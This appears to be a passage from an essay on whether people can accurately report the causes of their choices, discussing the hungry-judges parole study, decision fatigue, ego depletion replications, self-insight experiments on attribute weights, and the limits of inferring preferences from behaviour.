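The researchers put similar questions to 23 defence lawyers, which allows a rough comparison with observers. None of the lawyers mentioned the order of cases when asked what influenced the judges. The board members and the lawyers rated the same four factors as most important: the prisoner's previous prison terms, whether he had a rehabilitation programme to go to, the severity of his crime and the time he had served. The first two consistently predicted the rulings, but the other two mostly did not. The two groups therefore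 seem to have been right and wrong about the same factors, much like the readers and observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment with the job applicant. They probably shared a theory of how parole works, which they could have got from the law, since it requires judges to consider how serious the offence was.

The survey shows that people on the boards didn't know about the pattern, which a judge could have found only by keeping count over many days. A judge may still have known that she was tired, and may have acknowledged, if asked, that tiredness influenced a particular ruling. Nobody asked the judges, straight after a ruling, why they had made it. The written verdicts might have contained their reasons, but Danziger and colleagues report only the verdicts' length.

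Suppose a judge refuses a prisoner parole just before lunch and writes that the prisoner is likely to reoffend. Tiredness may have made the risk look greater to her, just as Professor Moody's mood made an essay look pedestrian. In that case, she gave her real reason but missed a cause of her decision. Or she may have refused because it was less work, and thought of the risk only when she had to write something. The data would show the same refusal in either case.

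### Whether prisoners with weaker cases came last

The rulings are evidence of fatigue only if the prisoners at the end of a session had cases as strong as those at the start. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did. They said the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, the lawyers couldn't predict the breaks, and the judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Prisoners at the two ends of a session had similar records and had served similar terms.

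Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disagreed. They re-examined the data, collected 227 further decisions and interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including three lawyers and a parole judge. They concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers usually went last in a session, and they are less likely to get parole. If so, the approval rate would fall during a session even if the judge never got tired.

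In *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) maintained that their result stood. The downward trend remained when they accounted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer. But in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) points out that they didn't say whether the trend was still as steep, and he thinks it probably wasn't.

### Whether the timing of breaks produced the pattern

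Glöckner's own objection would apply even if the order of cases were random. He simulated a judge who never tires and makes no errors, but has a rough time limit for each session. When she sees that the next case would take her past the limit, she stops and hears it after the break. Favourable rulings take longer, so she tends to put off the cases that will end in one.

Suppose a judge has five minutes left before a break. In Glöckner's simulation, 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. At the overall approval rate, about 36 of 100 waiting cases would end favourably and 64 unfavourably, but only about four of the favourable cases and 29 of the unfavourable ones would fit. If she hears one of those, the chance of a favourable ruling is about 13%, compared with 36% for the whole group. The long cases she puts off come first in the next session,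 which is why the approval rate jumps after the break.

The simulated fall was about as steep as the real one. But this judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, which Glöckner admits is a strong assumption. He suggests that the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer might indicate the length. When he simulated a judge who couldn't tell and simply stopped once a case had gone past the limit, the pattern disappeared. It came back only when he also left out the last 5% of cases, as the original study did, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before, and even then the fall was only about 15%.

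Glöckner showed that scheduling could produce the whole pattern, but not that it did. To find out, researchers needed to check whether the real judges put off long cases.

### A second set of rulings

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, made this check with 804 other rulings from the same setting. Two of the four had worked on the original study. In the new data, the approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Meier and colleagues estimate that each place further back in the queue lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. Going eleventh instead of first would therefore lower his chance by about 14 points. That is a large difference to leave to chance, but far smaller than the original graph suggests.

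If judges put off long cases until after a break, the first cases in a session should be longer than the later ones. Meier and colleagues found almost no relation between a case's position and its length. The decline also remained, though it was smaller, when they left out the first three or the last three cases.

They did find that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right about the lawyers. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives about three points, so in these data lawyers can explain only a small part of the difference in parole rates. The rates also declined both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without.

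These checks make it more likely that a prisoner's place in the queue mattered. They are less convincing than an independent replication, because two of the original researchers took part and a confidentiality agreement prevents the team from sharing the data. The accounts of how the queue formed also differ. In the 2011 account, the lawyers' arrival decided the order, but only about 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer. According to Meier and colleagues, officials said the prison service set the order at random, though late vans and lawyers could change it.

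It is also unclear why judges became harsher when they heard a case later in the order. Meier and colleagues mention hunger, bad mood and fatigue from repeated choices as possible causes, but leave the question to future research. They also cite a study of asylum judges, who heard up to five cases a day and were *less* likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. If tired judges always defaulted to refusal, the later applicants should have been less likely to receive asylum.

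### Medical decisions late in a shift

Medicine offers many more decisions to study. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of prolonged deciding builds up. Earlier studies summarised in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* found more inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions, more opioid prescriptions and fewer breast and colon cancer screenings at later appointments. A Swedish study of an orthopaedic clinic, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, found that patients who saw a surgeon near the end of a shift were 33 percentage points less likely to be scheduled for an operation.

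But patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early. People with jobs may prefer late appointments, and a clinic may book its simpler cases last. A doctor who is running behind may also skip steps without being tired. A larger sample doesn't solve this. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2 million medical encounters, but it too looked back at what doctors had done, so any change over the day could come from differences between patients.

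Researchers also lack a clear way to predict which option a tired person will choose. Tired judges supposedly refuse requests, while tired general practitioners prescribe and tired surgeons don't operate. For nurses on a Scottish telephone helpline, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) treated referring the caller to another professional the same day as the easy and cautious choice. Each of these is plausible, but a researcher who decides which option is easy after seeing the data could interpret almost any trend as fatigue.

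Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, similarly criticize earlier research, most of which looked for patterns in old records without preregistration. Their own study was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the hypotheses and planned analysis before the results were known. They examined decisions at a national telephone service that gives medical advice and directs callers to care, and found no evidence of decision fatigue. According to a blog post by the company Risely, the study covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. One of the researchers, Gustav Tinghög, had also spoken for the surgeon study when Linköping University (2019) announced it, so the team is unlikely to have set out to dismiss the idea.

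This is better evidence than the older studies, because the team had less freedom to choose an analysis that suited the result. But it comes from one kind of work, and a nurse who answers calls with set breaks may never get as tired as a doctor at the end of a long night.

Unlike the parole study, *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* is based on interviews with the people making the decisions. General practitioners and nurse practitioners said that their decisions got worse during a shift, that they prescribed antibiotics and benzodiazepines (a type of sedative) more often, and that being tired or hungry affected their judgement. So people sometimes do mention fatigue when they explain their decisions. They may do so readily when the conversation is about long shifts, and when fatigue is seen as a problem with the shift rather than with them.

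But these clinicians were describing their work in general. One who prescribed an antibiotic at four in the morning might still have told the patient that it was for a chest infection, and believed it. Clinicians could also blame tiredness when it had no effect, because everyone knows that tired people make mistakes and the explanation seems plausible. The students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor blamed the noise for ratings that it had not detectably changed. If the finding from the telephone service holds for other medical work, some clinicians may be making the same mistake about their shifts. To find out, researchers would have to compare each clinician's account with that clinician's prescriptions.

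### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues interpreted their results in terms of *ego depletion*, the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that self-control draws on a limited reserve. In this theory, resisting temptation, concentrating and making choices use up the reserve, and rest, food or a better mood can restore it. As evidence that making choices uses it up, Danziger and colleagues cite a study in which German car buyers became more likely to accept the manufacturer's default as they chose more features.

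In a typical laboratory test, one group does a task that requires self-control, while another does an easier version. Both groups then do a second task that also requires self-control. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

The usual measure of the difference is *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If *d* is 0, a person picked at random from one group is equally likely to do better or worse than a person picked from the other. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Glöckner calculates that the fall in the original parole study, from 65% to 5%, corresponds to a *d* of 1.96.

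The depletion effect is far smaller in the laboratory. Glöckner cites a 2013 analysis with estimates between −0.10 and 0.25 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people with the same procedure and found a *d* of 0.04, which was not statistically significant. With a *d* of 0.04, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the other group about 51% of the time, compared with about 92% for a *d* of 1.96.

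Two later projects of this kind, both published in 2021, had similar results. One, led by Kathleen Vohs, involved 36 laboratories and 3,531 people and found a non-significant *d* of 0.06. The other, led by Junhua Dang, involved 12 laboratories and found a small but significant effect of 0.10.

In a Nautilus article, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that the parole effect is too large for any psychological mechanism to have caused it, and that psychologists should stop citing it. His argument is good against the drop from 65% to nearly zero, but less persuasive against the smaller decline in the newer rulings. Judging prisoners for hours may well also be more tiring than a short laboratory task. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, finds that legal scholars still commonly cite the hungry judges as proof of human bias, especially when recommending that courts use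 AI.

### Fatigue as a signal to stop

The replications are evidence against the idea that a few minutes of self-control can noticeably drain a mental reserve, but they don't rule out mental fatigue. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* describes an alternative view, in which mental fatigue signals that continuing may be worth less than doing something else. On this view, the judge at the end of the morning can still examine another case, but each minute spent on it seems less worthwhile than it did earlier.

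In the rule V − λC, fatigue as an empty reserve would limit how much work C a person can do, while fatigue as a signal would raise λ, the weight given to each unit of work. If fatigue is a signal, a bigger reward should get more effort out of a tired person, just as a payment of ten cents made Kool and colleagues' players more willing to give up a slow plan. A bigger reward couldn't do this if the person's reserve were empty.

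The two accounts also differ in what they suggest people could report. A reserve might run down without anyone feeling it, but a signal to stop presumably works by being felt, as boredom, weariness or a wish to do something else. If so, the customer who closes the tariff table late at night probably has enough evidence to name her tiredness.

### Hunger mistaken for a feeling about someone else

A person who feels a bodily state may still attribute it to the wrong cause. In 2019 the psychologists Jennifer MacCormack and Kristen Lindquist tested this with hunger. In online experiments, they showed people a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant picture, followed by a Chinese character whose meaning was unclear, and asked how pleasant the character was. Hungrier people rated the characters as less pleasant, but only after an unpleasant picture. Hunger seems to have added to a bad feeling that already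 had an apparent source.

They then asked more than 200 students to come to the laboratory either hungry or fed. Some of the students first did a writing exercise that directed their attention to their emotions. All of them worked on a tedious computer task until the computer crashed, as planned, and a researcher blamed them for it. Among the students who had not done the exercise on emotions, the hungry ones reported more stress and hatred than the fed ones and found the researcher more judgemental. Hunger made no such difference among those who had.

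MacCormack and Lindquist's experiment is the best evidence in this section that people can mistake a bodily state for a response to something outside them, because the researchers controlled who was hungry. A hungry student who called the researcher harsh thought she was only describing the researcher, but her hunger had contributed to her judgment. She was giving an opinion, though, not explaining a choice. The experiment would have been closer to the parole judges' situation if the students had decided, say, whether to recommend the researcher for a job, and then explained why.

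The writing exercise also makes the missing study harder to run with judges or doctors. If paying attention to a feeling weakens its influence, asking a judge before each ruling how tired she is might change the ruling. The researcher would have to ask afterwards, when the judge may no longer remember how tired she was.

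## How accurately people report their own choice processes

We can't tell from one refusal of parole whether the judge weighed the prisoner's record carefully or was too tired to. We can learn more from a long series of choices by the same person. If someone chooses between the homes in each of a hundred pairs and nearly always takes the bigger one, size clearly influences her choices a lot, and a researcher can ask whether she knows it.

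### Inferring weights from choices

The usual method treats each option as a list of scores. A home might score 0.7 for size and 0.4 for its kitchen, where 0 is the worst on offer and 1 the best. If the scores are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the person's attribute weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, the home is worth

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

to her. The researcher finds the weights that make her actual choices most likely and compares them with the ones she states.

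In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies comparing the weights people stated with those inferred from their judgements, and the two matched only partly. Drawing on that review and later work, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) conclude in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that people's insight into their own judgements is real but partial, and depends on how researchers measure it. They note that a poor match can have causes other than a lack of insight. A person may judge too inconsistently to have steady weights to report, or the researcher may have measured floor area when the person was thinking of how spacious a home felt.

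Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes self-insight studies as comparing two accounts of how a person makes judgments, one from statistical analysis and one from her own description. When the two disagree, either may be wrong.

People's descriptions of their choices can be inaccurate partly because it is hard to put a number on the weight they gave each factor. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people could recognise their own weights among other people's. About half of the doctors in the later prescribing study also did so.

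Morris and colleagues criticise the studies of the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes in full, when people often use heuristics. Suppose someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.5, and the kitchen and quietness 0.3 each. Home A scores 0.7 for size and 0.4 for each of the other two. Home B scores 0.4 for size and 0.6 for each of the other two. Which home she picks depends on how she uses the weights.

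| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 0.59 | 0.56 | A |
| Look only at the most important attribute | 0.7 | 0.4 | A |
| Count all three attributes equally | 1.5 | 1.6 | B |
| Give the better home on each attribute that attribute's whole weight | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |

She cares about the same things in every row. A researcher who wrongly assumed that she weighs everything could infer the wrong weights from her choices and then blame her for misreporting them.

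### A hundred choices between homes or films

The 2025 study by Morris and colleagues allowed for all these methods. Across its five smaller studies, 723 people made choices and 421 were observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, and a table listed nine attributes of each option. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants later had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

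Morris and colleagues tested the three heuristics in the last three rows of the table above. The last one can be combined with either of the other two, so there were six possible methods, including weighing everything. The researchers estimated which method each person had probably used and which weights fitted best. Only 40% of people weighed everything. When they tried the procedure on simulated choosers, whose methods and weights they knew, it identified the right heuristics for more than 80% of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

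After the 100 choices, participants read a description of each heuristic and rated how well it matched what they had done. They also rated how much each attribute had mattered, ticked the ones they had cared about, and picked the one they had used most.

The stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute and could score a perfect 1 by naming it. Without the people who used a single attribute, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

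People could also have scored well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. To check this, Morris and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the three attributes that each person had weighted most heavily. The averages were still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, but 0.42 for films. People choosing films evidently had a much rougher idea of how much weight they had given each of their top three attributes relative to the others.

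Participants were less accurate about their method. They named the right combination of heuristics 35% and 36% of the time for homes and 47% for films, well above the one in six expected from random guessing. Most people were still wrong about at least part of how they had chosen.

People's accuracy in reporting how they made their choices ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference. Even questionnaires about how well people understood themselves did not predict their accuracy. We therefore can't assume that a friend who seems to know her own mind explains her choices more accurately than other people do.

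### Observers and experts

Morris and colleagues paired each observer with one of the choosers. The observer watched all 100 of that person's choices and then answered the same questions about them. Only the observers earned a bonus for accurate answers, so low motivation is unlikely to explain why they did worse than the choosers.

The choosers' correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the observers' correlations were about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method. The observers therefore learned a good deal about how someone had chosen homes just by watching, but the choosers knew more.

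This is much better evidence for introspection than Nisbett and Bellows had against it, because it comes from comparing individuals instead of group averages. But choosers may also have known more from past experience, such as living beside a noisy motorway.

Morris and colleagues give three replies. First, people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, although they should have had more past choices to draw on. Second, the tables looked unlike everyday choices, so memories of everyday choices would have been of limited help. Third, observers who resembled their chooser in traits such as age and sex did no better than other observers, although they might be expected to share more of the chooser's assumptions.

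The first two replies are somewhat persuasive. The third is weaker, because two women of the same age and background can feel very differently about traffic. Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out an explanation that doesn't involve introspection. They suggest altering people's choices with subtle visual cues whose effects would be hard to guess, then seeing whether people can report what changed.

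Someone in a choice experiment may also remember thinking "too much traffic" thirty times and infer that traffic mattered to her. Nisbett and Wilson would call this knowledge of the contents of her thoughts rather than of the process that produced her choices. The distinction hardly matters to a friend who just wants to know what she cares about.

The researchers also described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts expected the stated and fitted weights to correlate at 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average. But the experts' average prediction for the right combination of heuristics was 36%, almost exactly what the studies found.

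The experts had reason to expect a low correlation. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, write that weights measured in different ways, such as stated and inferred weights, typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.70. The new figures for homes are well above that range, either because older methods understated what people know or because this task made the weights unusually easy to report.

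### What people weighed and how they simplified

People seem to know what they weighed better than how they simplified the choice, although an average correlation of 0.80 and a success rate of 35% are on different scales and can't be compared directly. A person counted as right about the method only if they were right about all three heuristics. Someone who was right about each one 71% of the time, independently, would be right about all three only 36% of the time.

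Morris and colleagues also report a measure that allows a fairer comparison. It gives the strength, in standard units, of the relation between what people reported and what the researchers inferred from their choices. In the three studies, it was 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52 for weights, but 0.22, 0.25 and 0.27 for heuristics. Measurement may explain part of this gap, because the researchers could recover weights more reliably than methods even from simulated choosers. But the procedure identified most simulated choosers' methods correctly, so measurement probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

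The difference matters because a resource limit would affect how people simplify their choices. If our electricity customer compared every charge on a good evening and only the unit rates on a bad one, her method would change but her priorities would not, and she could describe those priorities equally accurately both times. If people are generally poor at reporting their method, they may well leave out the part of the choice process that depends on effort.

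This is an interpretation rather than a finding, because Morris and colleagues did not vary how tired people were, how long they had or how much work the choices took. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, which gave everyone at least some time to read the table. We also don't know why anyone used a heuristic. A person who looked only at size may have wanted to save effort, or may not have cared about anything else.

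Someone could correctly report "I just went by size" without knowing that she would also have looked at the kitchens if the table had contained fewer numbers. None of the six methods describes what the customer did when she closed the page. Participants could not keep a home they already had or refuse to choose.

### Help that people don't usually get

Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, but didn't say that questions would follow. People comparing tariffs at home get no such instruction. Since every chooser received it, the study can't show how much the instruction improved their answers.

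Participants also saw the attributes listed, first in the choices and again in the questions, so they only had to judge how much each one had mattered. The researchers acknowledge that most everyday choices don't come as tables of attributes, and that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute is less explicit.

Before showing the list, the researchers asked participants to describe in their own words how they had chosen, but the article doesn't analyse these answers. Its high correlations therefore come from ratings on a prepared list, whereas people answer a friend's question like "Why do you stay with them?" in their own words.

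The study also did not test whether people could report influences outside the list, such as the effect of position that the stocking shoppers denied. Morris and colleagues randomly placed the options on the left or right and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. This was sensible, because such people were probably not reading the table, but it also removed people with a strong tendency to choose one side. They did not ask the remaining participants whether position had influenced them.

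A second study does cover influences of this kind. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, gave 727 people tasks that produce 11 well-known biases. One was the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. The researchers then asked people whether and how each bias had affected them. Correlations between the answers and the actual effects ranged from 0.3 to 0.45.

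So people have some awareness of influences they wouldn't give as reasons, and many participants were almost perfectly accurate. But these correlations are much lower than those for attributes of homes. And because the researchers asked about each bias, their results don't show how many people would have mentioned it unprompted.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in data from 1,396 people who had said how important seven qualities of an AI system's answers were to them and had then rated actual answers. Features that the survey hadn't asked about, such as an answer's length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as measures of the seven qualities calculated from the answers' text. People may have known that length mattered to them, but someone could report perfectly how much each of the seven qualities mattered to her and still leave out much of what she was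 responding to.

### Treating a fitted model as the truth

Morris and colleagues call a report accurate when it agrees with the model that best fits the person's choices. Their models assume that the person used the same weights and method throughout, and that one attribute never changed how much another mattered. The last assumption is false for someone who minds a small kitchen only when the whole home is small.

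The researchers checked their assumptions and found no strong violations. They argue that any remaining errors in the models would add noise and make people look less accurate than they were.

This is right if the errors are random, but the model and the person's own account might be wrong in the same way. Suppose a woman usually takes the bigger home, but chooses based on the garden when two homes are about the same size. The model might include only size, because size explains nearly all her choices. She might also say she looked only at size, because that's the simplest account of what she did. She would then score a perfect 1, although both descriptions leave out the garden. Such agreement could make people look more accurate than they are, and nobody knows how common it is.

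### Lower accuracy about schools and food

Cash and Oppenheimer found much lower accuracy when people chose between high schools. In the first of their four studies, 191 people made 14 choices, each between three imaginary schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across the four studies, stated weights correlated with those inferred from people's choices at only 0.34 to 0.54 on average. Parents of high school children did no better than a general sample.

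These figures conflict less with those of Morris and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Morris and colleagues compared the nine weights *within* each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and compared weights *across* people. If everyone put graduation rate first and class trips last, and said so, each person's stated weights would closely match her inferred ones. But the correlation across people would still be near zero if those who cared most about graduation rates were no more likely than others to say they cared so much.

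Some of the shortfall also comes from measurement. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always followed their stated weights, yet the stated and inferred weights correlated at only 0.79. The correlation for real people in that study was 0.52, so they seem to have had clear gaps in their self-knowledge. The true gap is probably smaller than these two numbers suggest, because the simulated people never chose carelessly or used a heuristic, and a real person who sometimes did so would have fallen short of 0.79 even if she knew her weights perfectly.

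Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that parents are likely to look for the wrong information and so choose worse schools. Yet the weights parents stated and the weights inferred from their choices predicted different choices in only 16% to 21% of decisions. An adviser who relied on what a parent said and one who had studied her choices would therefore make the same prediction about four times out of five, though a wrong prediction in the remaining cases could still matter a lot to the child.

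The lowest agreement between people's reports and their choices comes from weak evidence, an undergraduate thesis called *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026). In it, 471 people made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9% of them gave the top rank to the attribute that had apparently influenced their choices most, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

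The inferred weights are more likely to be the problem here. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices to measure one person's weights on nine attributes accurately, and Farber had 27. He could not identify a systematic strategy for 53.8% of participants. If a person's choices show no clear pattern, an attribute may get the largest inferred weight by chance, and her own ranking could be right even though it doesn't match the weights. People may also choose food less consistently than homes, in which case they might have no stable weights to report.

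### Whether people can learn to introspect

If paying attention to their own thinking helped the people choosing homes, training might help others. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, develops this idea from an experiment in which people busy with another task failed to notice a gorilla walking through the scene, though they could easily have seen it with attention. Morris suggests that many mental processes go unnoticed in the same way, and calls this *internal inattentional blindness*.

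If this hypothesis is right, the first premise of our argument needs qualifying, because people could notice some causes that seem closed to introspection once they learned what to pay attention to. Morris doesn't expect people to be able to notice every cause this way. For example, a woman judging how common murder is might notice that she is relying on how easily examples come to mind, but not how her memory finds them.

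Many kinds of therapy and meditation assume that people can learn to report their own choice processes more accurately, and those who practise them often say that they have. Morris doesn't count such reports as good evidence, because people could be mistaken about their own progress. A few experiments are also relevant. After researchers directed people's attention to their automatic attitudes, a later test showed that people had become able to report them accurately. Feedback on how well people's confidence matched their performance improved that match, even in a different task. But Morris calls this evidence very limited, and "suggestive at best".

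He argues that a proper test would have to direct people's attention to a process, check their reports against objective evidence, and show that any improvement didn't come from better guessing. The last part is the hardest, because people who learned in a course that shoppers often prefer the item on the right might report the effect of position more accurately without having observed it in themselves.

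Morris suggests using training that has nothing to do with the choice being studied. A meditation course, for example, gives people no reason to think they care more about fuel economy than about horsepower. He also suggests giving observers the same training. If the training improved people's accounts of themselves more than the observers' accounts of them, better guessing would be a less likely explanation for the improvement.

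Researchers have trained AI language models to describe their choices more accurately. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Plunkett and colleagues gave models hidden attribute weights by training them on thousands of example choices. The models' reports of these weights initially correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. Training on examples of accurate reports raised this to about 0.75 for new kinds of choice. Because the researchers had set the weights themselves, they could check the reports in a way that nobody can with a person. People may not learn to report their weights in the same way.

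In the grant proposal *Self-reflective accuracy across subclinical dimensions of psychopathology*, Morris planned to add his measure of accuracy to a clinical trial of mindfulness training for heavy drinkers. He wanted to test whether the training helped them report more accurately how they made choices involving alcohol.

Even effective training might be least useful for noticing when limited mental resources affect a choice. Morris points out that observing a choice as it happens takes mental effort, because a person has to attend to her own thinking and to the options at once. Someone who is simplifying a choice because she is tired has little energy left for this. For example, a customer comparing tariffs at the end of a long day would have to monitor her own thinking while reading a table she is already reluctant to read.

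## Separating what people want from the limits they choose under

We can check what people say about their preferences by looking at what they choose. Economists call the preferences people report *stated preferences*, and those an observer infers from their choices *revealed preferences*. Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference assumes that people choose rationally. Under that assumption, if our customer could have switched suppliers and didn't, she must have preferred to stay.

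She passes this check, since she says she trusts her supplier and she stays with it. But if comparing tariffs was too much work, she would have stayed anyway, and when her friend asked why, she would have looked for an explanation that fitted. Her words and behaviour would then agree without showing that she values the supplier.

### Two explanations of one choice

Suppose, with simpler numbers than before, that switching would save her £30. Here are two hypotheses about why she stays:

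- Hypothesis A: her loyalty to the supplier is worth £35 to her, and comparing tariffs costs her nothing.
- Hypothesis B: her loyalty is worth nothing, but comparing tariffs costs her £40 in effort.

Under A, she stays because £35 is more than £30. Under B, she stays because switching would leave her £10 worse off once we count the effort. She would also stay if she valued her loyalty at £20 and avoiding the effort at £15. Her choice shows only that the two values add up to more than £30, which is true of many pairs.

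Her statement is weak evidence for A. Suppose A is true for 100 customers and B is true for another 100, and that 90 of the first group and 60 of the second say "I trust them". Of the 150 who say it, 90 are loyal, so hearing it raises the probability of A from 0.50 to only 0.60. If 90 of the second group said it too, the probability would stay at 0.50.

Suppose a friend does the comparing for these 150 customers and hands each of them a form to sign, and 10% of the loyal customers (9) and 90% of the others (54) switch. If our customer switches, the probability of B is 54 in 63, or about 0.86. If she still doesn't switch, the probability of A rises to about 0.93.

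These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a test can provide stronger evidence than an answer. "I trust them" is one and a half times as likely under A as under B, while switching is nine times as likely under B as under A. Asking her again wouldn't make up the difference, because she would probably give the same answer under either hypothesis.

If the friend could also vary the saving, he could measure both her loyalty and the effort of comparing in pounds. Suppose she switches for any saving above £20 when he does the comparing, but only for savings above £35 when she has to do it herself. Then her loyalty is worth £20 to her, and avoiding the effort is worth £15.

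This works only if removing the work changes nothing else. A friend who has compared the tariffs for her also seems to be recommending the new company, and she may not want to disappoint him after he has gone to the trouble. Either reason might lead a customer to switch even if she is loyal to her current company.

### Wants and planners

Computer scientists meet the same problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function scores each action a person might take in each situation, and so describes what she wants. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method has become important in robotics. Researchers have used it, for example, to guide self-driving cars through unfamiliar surroundings.

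Even if a person chooses perfectly, her behaviour doesn't determine her reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that adding a bonus for arriving in a situation and taking it back when she leaves doesn't change her behaviour. Some ambiguities are harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which option she prefers. Observers can resolve others by watching perfect choosers in enough different environments.

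Real people don't choose perfectly, and this creates a worse ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner contains all her limits and biases. If π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, then

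p(R) = π

An observer sees the policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce the same policy whatever the person wanted. So even someone who knew everything the customer would ever do couldn't rule out any reward function.

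Her policy already includes what she would do if her friend compared the tariffs for her. The test in the last section seemed to separate A from B only because we assumed she plans sensibly in both situations. Somebody could instead propose that she adores her supplier but plans badly whenever she doesn't have to read a table.

That proposal sounds absurd, partly because it is needlessly complicated. So perhaps we could pick out the right pair using *Occam's razor*, the rule that we should prefer simpler explanations.

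### Whether simplicity finds the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it wouldn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it, which mathematicians call its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They then construct three simple but useless explanations of a person's behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces whatever she does.
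- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks the option with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Any correct explanation must contain enough information to produce her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of these three explanations adds only a few lines to a program that produces her behaviour, so no correct explanation can be much simpler than they are.

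We can also take the true explanation, reverse everything the customer wants, and reverse her planner so that the planner aims for what she doesn't want. The two changes cancel out, so the explanation still predicts the same behavior. The reversed explanation is hardly longer than the true one, but anyone who acted on it would give her the opposite of what she wants.

The argument assumes that the observer knows the person's whole policy. This makes the result stronger, because more data wouldn't help. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character and every other explanation is very long, but this isn't a serious weakness.

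The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They point out that a sensible explanation would have to account for how strongly each bias affects a person, including why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and they may change their minds. After thousands of years of work on human rationality, nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from what they do.

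All this suggests that the sensible explanation is complex, but it could still be the simplest one available. If people really have wants and a planner, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain both. Since the useless explanations need a program for the behaviour, they would then contain the sensible explanation plus a few extra lines. One can also invent useless explanations in physics, such as a universe that starts empty and has a single law listing everything that will ever happen, but few people conclude from this that physicists shouldn't prefer simple theories.

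This is a good objection to the claim that simplicity would lead us to the wrong pair, but it assumes that the brain divides into wants and a planner, which it may not. Even if it does, the right pair would be simpler by only a few lines, and no evidence could favour it further, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour.

Such ties are harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter which one we use for prediction. But the customer's friend needs more than a prediction, because he wants to know whether getting her to switch would be doing her a favour. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly says that we should look for people's preferences in order to satisfy them, rather than to predict what they will do.

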